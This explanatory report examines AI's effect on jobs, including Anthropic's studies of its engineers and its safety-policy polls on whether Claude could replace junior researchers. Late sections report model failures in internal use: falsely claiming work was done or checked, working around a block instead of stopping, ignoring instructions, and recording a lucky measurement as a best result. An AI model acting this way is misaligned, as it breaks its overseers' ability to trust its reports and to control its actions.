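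The count can also be far too low. It includes only announced layoffs for which the company named AI, so it misses hiring freezes, teams that shrink as people leave, and freelancers whose clients stop hiring them. Companies worried about their reputation have a reason not to mention AI. Goldman's estimate of 11,000 jobs lost a month is about twice the average monthly number of layoffs attributed to AI, even though it is a net figure.

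Workers blame AI for job losses far more often than companies do. According to Fortune, 3% of workers have already lost a job to AI. If that share held for everyone on a US payroll, it would amount to nearly 5 million people, more than 20 times Goldman's count. But dismissed workers often have to guess at the reason, so this figure may be as unreliable as the companies' own.

### What employers plan

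Most German employers expect AI to make no difference to their hiring over the next two years. Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 firms in manufacturing and the information economy in the summer of 2026.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Far more firms expect a decrease than an increase, especially for juniors. Rost and Stephany had predicted that AI would raise demand for experienced staff, but managers expected that demand to fall too. Only about 12% of the firms contacted are in the sample, and large firms are overrepresented. The answers also don't show how many jobs are involved, since a firm that plans to hire nine people instead of ten counts the same as one that plans to hire none.

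In an experiment within the survey, managers imagined that they needed extra capacity for work that juniors usually do. Half of them, chosen at random, read about standardised tasks, such as maintaining data, and the rest read about tasks that required judgment. They then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a junior, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.2 for standardised tasks and about half a point lower for tasks that required judgment. Juniors therefore seem to be at risk largely because of the tasks employers give them, and a firm that gave them work requiring more judgment might have more reason to keep hiring them. Managers whose firms already used more kinds of AI were also more willing to use it instead of hiring.

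A survey of German tax advisers suggests that employers may keep staff even when they believe software could do most of the work. For *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) asked advisers how much of their profession's work computers could do. The advisers gave much lower estimates than a government research institute, which had calculated that computers could do 100% of core tasks for tax clerks and 62% for tax advisers. The researchers then showed the institute's figures to a randomly selected group of the advisers.

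Those who saw the figures raised their estimates, especially for clerks, and expected higher revenue and profits. But they didn't change their plans to hire or dismiss staff, or the number of jobs they advertised. They expected to pass on very little of the gain as higher wages.

German tax advice is unusual because a fee schedule largely fixes prices and firms have struggled for years to find clerks. Brüll and colleagues think firms would use the time saved to serve more clients. Once firms run out of extra clients, they may need fewer clerks. The survey also ran from November 2024 to April 2025, and reading that software could do a clerk's job persuades people less than watching it do the job.

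### Are workers' fears ahead of events?

The average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years, which is far above the rate of loss in the labour data. If layoffs of 1.6 million are 1% of payrolls, there are about 160 million jobs, and 20% of them is 32 million. For workers to be right on average, 1.3 million people would have to lose their jobs to AI every month, nearly as many as employers now lay off for all reasons. Goldman's estimate of 11,000 jobs a month comes to 264,000 over two years, or less than 0.2% of jobs. Even if the true figure is ten times Goldman's estimate, workers expect more than ten times as many losses as the present rate would produce.

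But workers were forecasting the next two years, while the studies measure the past. Hartley and colleagues' data on job adverts end in February 2025 and their data on job loss end in November 2025, so neither covers the effects of 2026's models. Many employers also haven't started using AI. Only 25% of US workplaces used it, according to the latest Census Bureau survey that Goldman cites.

Job losses may also not come until a recession. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports research by the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs, who found that companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until downturns. Routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell as a share of US jobs in four downturns (the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020) and never returned to their earlier share. Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers in total.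 Goldman expects no recession in 2027 and thinks larger losses will come later.

A low rate of job loss today could lead to very different outcomes in ten years. Goldman's figure of 11,000 jobs lost a month is about 0.08% of US jobs a year. The table shows the share of today's jobs that AI would eliminate if that rate stayed the same, grew by half each year or doubled each year.

| Yearly rate of loss | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
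|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.16% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Grows by half each year | 0.21% | 1.1% | 9% |
| Doubles each year | 0.25% | 2.5% | 63% |

After two years, the best and worst cases differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which no labour survey could reliably detect. After ten years, the worst case has eliminated most of today's jobs, while the best is barely noticeable. These cases only illustrate how growth compounds, because nobody has yet measured how fast the rate is changing.

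Job losses from AI could well stay small. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects the core of many jobs to shrink while the work of supervising and checking AI grows. The political writer Richard Hanania argues that managers keep employees for reasons unrelated to output, such as having someone to share the blame when things go wrong.

The results so far count against a steady risk of losing a job to AI. If workers had faced a 20% chance of this every two years since ChatGPT's release, more than a third of them would have lost a job to AI by now. Anyone who expects AI to take most jobs within ten years has to believe losses will accelerate sharply.

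## What did Anthropic's engineers say about their own future?

Software engineers at AI companies should be among the first to notice if job losses from AI accelerate. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed and interviewed its own engineers and researchers about how Claude was changing their work. They said they were getting much more done. Some expected AI to make them irrelevant in the long run, some were optimistic about their profession, and many said it was hard to predict what their careers would look like in a few years.

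### How Anthropic ran the study

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), published in December, combines a survey of 132 people, interviews with 53 of them, and an analysis of 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code in February and August 2025.

About half of the respondents (68) answered open posts in the company's internal chat channels. For the rest, the researchers picked 20 teams from the organisation chart and messaged five to ten people in each. They contacted 207 people this way, and 64 replied. They then interviewed the first 53 people who responded.

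The answers to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* weren't anonymous, since the first of its 24 questions is the respondent's name. The others cover experience, use of Claude and productivity. None is about losing a job, so everything in the study about careers comes from the interviews.

### What Claude did for them in August 2025

In August 2025, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 50%, up from 20%. Anthropic describes both figures as having more than doubled, but the productivity estimates imply that output grew by only 25%. An engineer who would have produced 100 units of work without AI would have produced 120 with it in August 2024 and 150 in August 2025.

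The usage figures are rough because people chose from bands 20 percentage points wide. Total AI use may also have grown faster than the averages suggest, because the question about the previous year covers "Claude/other AI tools", while the question about the present covers only Claude.

Self-reported productivity is even less reliable. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which developers working on their own code took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up. Anthropic replies that its staff avoid giving Claude the kinds of task that caused the slowdown. It also points out that engineers merged 67% more code changes per day after the company adopted Claude Code. That supports the direction of the estimates, although engineers can also merge more changes by making each one smaller.

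Respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude, such as extra experiments, dashboards and small repairs to untidy code. If Claude was involved in 59% of all work, this new work made up about 16% of the total, or 24 of the engineer's 150 units. So roughly half of her 50 extra units did not replace anyone's labour, while the rest were ordinary work that Anthropic might otherwise have needed more people to do.

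More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" 0% to 20% of their work to Claude, the lowest range offered. They mostly worked alongside it and checked what it produced. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking and others to mean a quick check, so the answers aren't strictly comparable.

The transcripts show Claude working more independently over six months:

| Claude Code sessions at Anthropic | February 2025 | August 2025 |
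|---|---|---|
| Longest run of actions without human input (average) | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human messages per session | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Difficulty of the task, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Share of sessions implementing new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Share of sessions on design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

The last row matters most for jobs. Interviewees consistently said they kept high-level design for themselves because it requires taste and knowledge of the organisation. Yet the share of Claude Code sessions used for design and planning grew tenfold in half a year. The transcripts show only proportions, and teams may have started using Claude Code for different things. Still, engineers who expected design work to protect their jobs had some reason for doubt. Many interviewees called the line between their work and Claude's a "moving target".

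### Optimism now, irrelevance later

One interviewee felt optimistic in the short term but thought that eventually "AI will end up doing everything and make me and many others irrelevant". Another described "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job".

The first interviewee's optimism and worry are compatible, since an engineer can gain from AI until it takes over the last of her tasks.

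Someone whose work becomes irrelevant might still stay employed for years, and the interviewees didn't say how soon they expected irrelevance or unemployment. A team lead said that "nobody knows what's going to happen" and that the important thing was to be adaptable. Another had very little confidence about which skills would be useful.

Other interviewees weren't worried. One said, "I feel generally very optimistic about the trajectory of the profession", but feared for junior developers. This engineer accepted that inexperienced people might release faulty code, but expected better safeguards, better teaching materials and learning from mistakes to solve the problem. Another had expected to feel scared or bored by this point but was excited about being able to do much more.

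### Losing the skills needed to check Claude

Several interviewees worried that their skills were fading. When engineers track down a difficult fault by hand, they read a lot of code and documentation that isn't relevant to the fault but teaches them how the whole system works. With Claude, they get straight to the fault and learn much less. One engineer used to study every setting of a new tool and could recall the details instantly when talking to teammates, but now had to ask AI.

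Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skill to check Claude's work but may lose that skill by letting Claude do the coding. A security engineer described a solution Claude had proposed as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior might suggest, and said only an experienced person would have seen the problem. Another interviewee worried less about being unable to write code than about being unable to use AI safely. Some staff solved problems without Claude to stay in practice.

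Others thought losing skills didn't matter. One admitted to losing software engineering skills but said, "I just don't need them anymore", and that the skills could come back if necessary. Another rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumes that people will one day go back to writing code by hand.

Some engineers compared the shift to Claude to earlier changes in programming. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, and most lost a deep understanding of it when newer languages began managing it automatically. But those languages are reliable enough that programmers rarely need to check how they handle memory. In August 2025, Claude's work still needed checking, so the comparison was premature. If Claude becomes that reliable, engineers will no longer need the skills they lost, but Anthropic will also need fewer engineers to supervise it.

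Later research supports part of the worry. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI help available on request, then without it again. Those who put more effort into solving the puzzles themselves improved more. How often they asked for help made no difference to their improvement once the researchers accounted for effort and initial ability. This suggests that using AI does little harm to learning unless it replaces a person's own thinking.

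*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined the records of 10,419 people who practised on the programming site Codeforces between 2018 and 2025. People whose records more strongly suggested that AI had replaced their practice tended to improve more slowly. The pattern didn't appear among people linked to teams at two elite contests, perhaps because qualifying requires skill without AI.

Both studies concern people learning a skill, so they are better evidence about junior engineers than about experienced ones who stop practising. One senior interviewee could judge Claude's answers thanks to years of programming "the hard way", but thought that someone starting now would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep learning instead of accepting whatever the model produced.

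### Missing the work itself

Some engineers felt a personal loss. One, who had been programming for 25 years and got much of their professional satisfaction from being good at it, said, "It's the end of an era for me." Another found spending the day prompting Claude "not very fun or fulfilling" compared with putting on music and writing the code. A third missed the calm concentration of reorganising code but would gladly give it up for the gain in productivity.

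Others discovered that they had cared about the results all along. "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code", one said.

Interviewees tended to give Claude the boring tasks, and one was less likely to use it for more exciting tasks. But the survey suggests that Claude was also doing a good deal of the enjoyable work. Respondents said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves, which, given the question's wording, implies that they would have enjoyed the other 56%.

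At Anthropic, Claude Code use grew most for building new features. Developers at other companies had hoped for a different division of labour. Khemka and Houck, cited by Choudhuri and colleagues, found that developers most wanted AI to take over repetitive work such as documentation. Fewer wanted it to write new code, which gave them a sense of accomplishment. In July 2025, Microsoft asked 860 of its developers what they didn't want AI to handle, according to *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026). *AI Where It Matters* (2025) concludes that developers wanted help with tedious tasks and their core work, but clear limits on AI's use in tasks central to their professional identity.

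### Fewer questions for colleagues

Employees now asked Claude first about things they used to ask colleagues. One asked far more questions than before but took 80% to 90% of them to Claude. About half of the interviewees said they worked with their team as much as ever. Some of the rest liked no longer taking up colleagues' time, while others disliked hearing "have you asked Claude?" when they wanted to talk to a person.

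This affects how juniors learn. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but acknowledged that they got better answers and learned faster. By asking colleagues less, juniors may miss benefits that are harder to measure, such as a senior colleague noticing that they are solving the wrong problem or remembering them when an interesting project comes up. Another senior engineer thought AI was making juniors bolder in the projects they took on.

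The isolation continued as Claude improved. Anthropic later reported that by May 2026 an employee was describing each favour asked of Claude instead of a colleague as "a lost bid for human collaboration". Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for Claude Code, said on a podcast that working with agents so much had begun to feel lonely (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees' work a 'lonely experience'*). In response, her team started holding hackathons, in which colleagues build something together in a short time, and lunches at which they program in pairs and show each other how they use Claude Code. Fung considers both a success, but Anthropic has published no measurements of either.

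The lunches may help more with loneliness than with mentoring. A company spokesperson told Rogelberg that people used to pair up to work through a hard problem together, and now increasingly do it to see how a colleague uses the tools. A junior can learn a lot from that, but not necessarily how to recognise a dangerous solution.

The team's normal working practices also give engineers fewer reasons to talk to each other. In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung advises engineers to ask Claude about a piece of code before looking for the person responsible for it. This saves time, and the "author" may know little about code that Claude wrote, but such questions are one of the most common reasons for two engineers to talk.

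Meta has had a similar problem. Members of a 6,500-person AI division there complained of menial tasks and little contact with other employees, according to Rogelberg. The chief technology officer called the company's communication about the division's restructuring "atrocious" and promised larger budgets for travel and social events. Those employees were unhappy about the work they did to improve the models, whereas Fung's team felt lonely because the models did so much of the work.

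### Plans to adapt

Many engineers already saw themselves as managers of AI agents. One estimated that at least 70% of their work had shifted to reviewing and revising code instead of writing it. Another expected to be accountable for "the work of 1, 5, or 100 Claudes".

Some engineers planned to specialise further, because reviewing AI's work properly would take deeper knowledge. Others expected to spend more time on strategy and on getting people to agree while AI did the implementation. One used Claude for career development, asking it for feedback on work and leadership. One staff member advised aspiring engineers to get good at having AI write code and to concentrate on higher-level concepts.

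Fung's account of hiring in 2026 suggests these plans were sensible. She looks for people with a good sense of what to build and for engineers with deep knowledge of computer systems, and cares less about how much code someone can produce. But a team needs only so many people with rare expertise, so these plans may not work for every engineer.

Reviewing code looks like less secure work. Anthropic found that as Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck. A bottleneck makes reviewers more valuable at first, but it also gave the company a strong reason to automate their work. By mid-2026, Claude was automatically reviewing every proposed change. Fung still wants human experts to check security-sensitive code and legal risk, but says the right balance will keep changing as models improve.

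### How much the study can show

The study doesn't give the share of staff who feared losing their job, because the survey had no question about this and the write-up describes the interviews with words such as "some" and "many". The day after publication, Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, put one interviewee's remark about working oneself out of a job into a headline about the company's engineers in general, though the remark shows only that at least one person felt this way.

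Counting the interviewees who expected to lose their job would have given only a rough estimate for all technical staff. If 10 of the 53 had expected to, the share among all technical staff could plausibly have been anywhere from 11% to 31%, even if Anthropic had chosen the interviewees at random.

Anthropic also did not publish some useful answers. It asked respondents how much of their work would involve Claude in 12 months and how much they would be able to delegate fully. Those 12 months ended in August 2026, so the company could now check how accurate these predictions were. Anthropic also asked about years of experience, but the study doesn't compare junior and senior staff, which would have helped to show who was most at risk.

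The survey and interviews covered only engineers and researchers at one company. Recruiters, lawyers and office managers at Anthropic may have felt differently, and so may programmers at a bank. Anthropic notes that its engineers are privileged, since they get early access to new tools and work in a relatively stable field.

The estimates of use and productivity are probably too high, because respondents were telling their employer, under their own names, how useful its main product was. People who were keen on Claude were more likely to reply, and the interviews went to whoever responded fastest. Respondents could also have misremembered the previous year, which could have distorted the comparison in either direction.

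The bias in what people said about their careers is harder to judge. An engineer at most companies might hesitate to tell her employer that her job will soon be pointless, but at an AI company this is a fairly ordinary opinion. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 AI researchers, including seven current and four former employees of leading AI companies. The current employees said colleagues regularly discussed AI taking over AI research, and some said leaders encouraged it. People who strongly believe in the technology are also more likely to join these companies.

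An Anthropic engineer therefore risked little by predicting that AI would eventually do everything, and probably risked more by admitting that she could no longer do her own job without Claude. So the study may understate the loss of skill, while accurately reporting or even exaggerating how much staff expected from AI in the long run.

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to be interviewed, and only 25 took part. They removed participants' names, which makes frank answers more likely. Loss of human relevance or employment came up as a concern in six of the interviews. The interviews were about the risks of automated AI research in general, and at least one of the six participants was a professor, so this figure doesn't show how many feared for their own jobs.

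The study's age is a bigger problem than any of these biases. The interviewees were describing the best Claude models of August 2025, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which still needed close supervision. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a company figure of more than 90% for November. Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, but the interviewees' opinions may have changed since.

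### Research at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI has published more detailed records of how its staff use AI, but nothing comparable about how they feel. *How agents are transforming work* (2026) covers Codex, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code. Until August 2025, Codex produced less than 10% of the text and code that the average employee generated with the company's tools. By June 2026, it was the main AI tool in every department, including legal and recruiting.

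The median researcher also generated 56 times as much output with AI in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median customer support worker generated 32 times as much, and the median legal department employee 13 times as much. These figures include all AI output, even drafts and failed attempts, so they don't measure how much more useful work people did.

OpenAI's records cover the non-technical staff whom Anthropic left out of its survey. More than a quarter of what people in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. Backend engineers at Anthropic also built user interfaces that they couldn't have built without AI. Gaining such abilities is good for these workers, but it may reduce demand for the specialists who used to do that work.

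*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind OpenAI's account, states that OpenAI isn't a typical organisation. Its staff know the models well and face no limits on how much they use them. The paper presents the company's records as a view of what AI use may look like elsewhere once unfamiliarity and usage limits are no longer obstacles.

Microsoft is a borderline case of an AI company, though it develops some models of its own. In August 2026, Choudhuri and colleagues invited 4,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey and analysed 331 answers to a question about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. Random invitations are better than open posts in chat channels, but about 9% responded, so enthusiasts may still be overrepresented.

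Of these answers, 45% described doing familiar work faster and 37% described doing work that had been out of reach or not worth the effort. Another 12% described new work that exists because of AI, such as directing agents and setting standards for them. One developer said that AI now wrote more than 90% of the team's code and that the team acted "as a protective layer, as a manager of agents". Another was glad to solve problems "without bothering my boss or my peers", a change that had saddened a senior engineer at Anthropic.

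Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge and lose the sense of identity they once got from it. People at Anthropic had expressed a very similar fear about supervision a year earlier. But this warning is mainly the researchers' own interpretation, since people asked about new abilities have little reason to mention the ones they have lost or the jobs they might lose.

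## Do AI companies' staff think a model could replace them?

Anthropic did not ask about job loss in its August 2025 survey, but it has since asked some of its technical staff whether a Claude model could do a junior colleague's work. In February and April 2026, about three in ten of those asked initially said that it already could, or that it had at least a 50% chance of being able to within three months. Anthropic concluded both times that the model couldn't. It has since relied mainly on its own judgement to decide, while Claude has taken over most of the coding.

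### Why Anthropic asks

Anthropic asks its staff this question because of its safety policy, not to plan its workforce. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for limiting catastrophic risks, lists abilities that would make a model more dangerous. In early 2026, one of these was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Such a model might speed up AI development so much that the company's safety checks couldn't keep up. If a model reached this level, Anthropic would have to describe the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them.

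By February 2026, automated tests were no longer enough to show that a model fell short, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. The company publishes these documents on abilities and risks with its major models. One test asks the model to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold one. Since the model had passed most of the tests, Anthropic based its verdict primarily on a survey of its staff.

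### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their field, able to do the job without anyone reorganising the work around it. It asked them to assume three months of improvements to the model's tools and its scaffolding (the software that guides a model through a long task). Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this one included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance.

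Eleven people answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do it. Some of the five who answered "likely" or "already" gave other answers that seemed to conflict with this. For example, a respondent might expect the model to replace a researcher but doubt that it could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different standard or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then gave the result as none out of 16.

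The respondents' comments help explain how they could disagree. Several thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job, and with some help it sometimes finished a week of junior work in less than a day. But it lacked taste in finding simple solutions, had trouble changing a plan in response to new information, and lost track of large codebases. It also couldn't manage itself through a week of ordinary, ambiguous work or weigh the organisation's priorities. A respondent could reasonably answer yes if they think of a junior as someone who completes assignments, but no if they think of one as a colleague.

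Anthropic said the case that the model could not replace staff was weaker than for any earlier model, and thought it very likely that models could soon cross the threshold.

### What METR made of the survey

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, reviewed the risk report in which Anthropic relied on this survey. It saw the questionnaire and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk.

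One of METR's main objections in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is that the lowest probability anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would still have counted none of them as expecting a replacement, even though a 40% chance within three months would alarm most junior researchers. METR recommends adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people type any percentage.

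The wording may also have encouraged cautious answers. Staff learned from the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide whether the model needed stricter safeguards. The key question was in a table of questions about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considers these minor problems. It is more concerned that people may be poor judges of AI's effect on their work, and especially of how much tools could improve a model they have barely used.

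Anthropic had good reason to check five puzzling answers, but it checked only answers that implied a more capable model. If all five people had misunderstood the question or changed their minds on reflection, some of the 11 people it didn't ask might have done so too. METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, found no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

METR (2026) also found a counting error in the original version of its review. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short, so the correct count was 15 people who thought replacement unlikely and one who gave no clear answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the point from its updated review.

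The sample size matters a lot for estimating what staff in general believe, though METR treats it as a minor issue. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random, five positive answers could mean that anywhere from 11% to 59% of all technical staff held that view. With no positive answers, the share could still be as high as a fifth.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model doing so. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing.

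### From staff polls to the company's own judgement

In April 2026, Anthropic polled 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it followed up with the respondents, as they had in February, but it didn't follow up this time.

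The fair comparison is therefore between first answers, which were five out of 16 in February and five out of 18 in April. A better model seems to have made no difference, but samples this small could only detect a huge change. Respondents may also have become harder to impress as they learned more about how Claude fails.

Anthropic described the April results as consistent with the model not being a drop-in replacement. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company should instead have asked whether the results ruled out the model being one, and he thought they didn't. His objection is sound, because we might see roughly the same split among 18 people whether the model fell just short or had just become good enough for some teams.

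The poll mattered less in April because the standard had changed. Under the new version of the policy, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or whether AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. This standard makes sense for safety, since the main danger is a loop in which AI speeds up its own development. But it makes the verdicts much less informative about jobs, because a model could take over every entry-level job without meeting the new standard for replacement.

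| Model | Date (2026) | Main basis for the verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Poll of 16 staff | Five positive answers at first, none after follow-up (one unclear) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Company's own judgement, plus a poll of 18 staff | Five positive answers, no follow-up; company says not close to replacing its researchers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Company's own judgement, plus failures found in 886 uses | Not close |
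| Claude Opus 5 | July | Company's own judgement | Not close |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | Company's own judgement, plus tests by METR | Not close |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made the judgement for Mythos Preview after talking to employees and observing the progress of research. Anthropic admits that the basis for this judgement will be hard for outsiders to assess, but it published examples of the model's failures. In one, a user asked the model to make some code faster. After improving the code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best.

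Anthropic collected Mythos 5's failures from a sample of 886 everyday uses inside the company. In 41 of them, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16, it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. In nine, it worked around a block instead of stopping, in four it ignored an explicit instruction, and in three it invented details. That makes 73 uses, or about 8%, if no use is counted twice.

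Many of the mistakes behind the 8% error rate were false reports of success, which makes the rate harder to tolerate than if the mistakes were obvious. After one software release, Mythos 5 told an engineer that everything looked healthy when it had checked for only one kind of error. It later undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. The engineer noticed, but would not have been there to do so if the employer had replaced them with the model. The true error rate may also be higher than 8%, since Anthropic used Claude to find the failures and Claude may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes.

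Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports no new poll about replacement. The company again based its verdict on its experience of using the model. It found that AI was speeding up engineering much more than research judgement. In a small trial, a model had 24 hours to plan a project and design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second, because it got stuck checking its own work. A competent researcher has a sense of how much checking a result needs, but Mythos 5 had been checking too little and Opus 5 checked too much.

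Outside evidence is again available for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic also offers to approved users, with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two, METR tested the model for ten working days and also used benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview that Anthropic provided. The model was impressive at speeding up the training of a small language model, where it got clear and frequent feedback, but it was below expert level at open-ended research and at judging arguments. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

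Anthropic has also built a test from problems that its engineers solved. The model receives the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at the time and has to find the cause of the problem. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Fable 5.1's underlying model scored lower. Anthropic also saw many weaknesses in the model compared with its own researchers, though these were more modest than in some earlier models.

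Anthropic is less sure of these conclusions than it was at the start of the year, partly because its models now pass its most concrete tests and partly because it sees early signs that progress may be speeding up. In October, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which is close to Anthropic's second condition. So a model could cross the safety threshold by speeding up research even if the company still employs all its researchers.

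These polls and verdicts all come from Anthropic, so staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft might answer differently. They are also about what a model can do, not how many people the company hires.

### Claude writes the code, but the engineers stay

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. In March 2026, the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much.

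The March question covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which excluded the dashboards and small repairs that had inflated the gains in August 2025. But respondents had to imagine working without AI, which many had not done for a long time. Anthropic expects the real gain was somewhat lower, and METR also suspects the staff's estimates were too high.

Earlier estimates were much lower. Staff reported producing 50% more in August 2025, and the median answer among the 16 people asked about Opus 4.6 was twice as much. The rise to four times as much can't be read as a trend because different people answered somewhat different questions each time, but it is large enough that some of it is probably real.

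The gains are smaller when measured by overall AI progress than by the amount of code written. Engineers added eight times as much code, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more code isn't necessarily better code. Staff thought they produced four times as much. Anthropic estimated that this less than doubled the pace of overall AI progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace would require a gain in individual productivity roughly ten times larger.

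An engineer whose coding is automated still has the rest of her job to do. Suppose she spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 24 hours on other work, such as planning, reviewing and talking to colleagues. If Claude writes 80% of the code and this takes none of her time, she finishes the same work in 27.2 hours and can produce about 1.5 times as much in a full week. If Claude writes all the code, she still needs 24 hours for the other work, so she can produce at most about 1.7 times as much. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole.

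To match the fourfold gain in output that the staff claimed, the engineer would have to finish her old week's work in ten hours. Faster coding alone could achieve that only if coding had taken up at least three-quarters of her time. So either many respondents had spent most of their week coding, or AI was also doing much of their testing, analysis and planning, or they overestimated the gain.

There is also more work to do. Anthropic reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Nobody lost a job when Claude did this work, because the company had been putting off work of this kind for lack of time.

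If each engineer could do the work of four, a company with a fixed amount of work could dismiss three-quarters of its engineers, even if no model could fill any of their posts unaided. Workers can therefore lose their jobs to AI without a drop-in replacement, and staff who answer no to Anthropic's question may still have good reason to worry. Anthropic expects that a company of 100 people will increasingly be able to do the work of 1,000. Such a company could grow without hiring or cut staff without producing less.

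### The work that staff keep

Anthropic describes a career in engineering as a move towards less specific instructions. A new employee might repair a broken export button, a more experienced one finds out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior decide what a team should build next quarter. Claude started with the first kind of work and has moved well into the second. On the most open-ended tasks people gave it in Claude Code, its success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged success, so the improvement is more trustworthy than the exact rate.

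People still choose the problems worth working on, decide whether to believe a result and notice when a line of research is leading nowhere. One employee thought humans were better at "seeing the bigger picture", and another said that people have the ideas and models implement and test them. Senior staff do most of this work, so even if people keep doing it, it offers little protection to someone applying for a first job.

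To test whether Claude was acquiring such judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It judged the model's suggestion better in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April.

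Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers chose badly, so this doesn't mean that Claude had better judgement than they did. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% rates held generally, over two-thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be poor for Mythos Preview to make the better choice more than half the time. But the rise from 51% to 64% took only five months, and Anthropic suspects that research taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire.

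Anthropic expects that people will stop writing code once Claude's is as good as theirs, and many of its staff thought it was roughly as good by mid-2026. People would then only review code, which Claude already does too. Anthropic checked past faults on its Claude website, all of which had got past its engineers, and found that an automated review would have caught about a third of them before release.

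### "Nothing I do matters"

In internal discussions that Anthropic quoted with employees' permission in June 2026, some staff described feeling superfluous. One hadn't written any code for about five months. Another thought that what Claude produced in a day or two, with very little help, would have been mildly impressive from a junior colleague.

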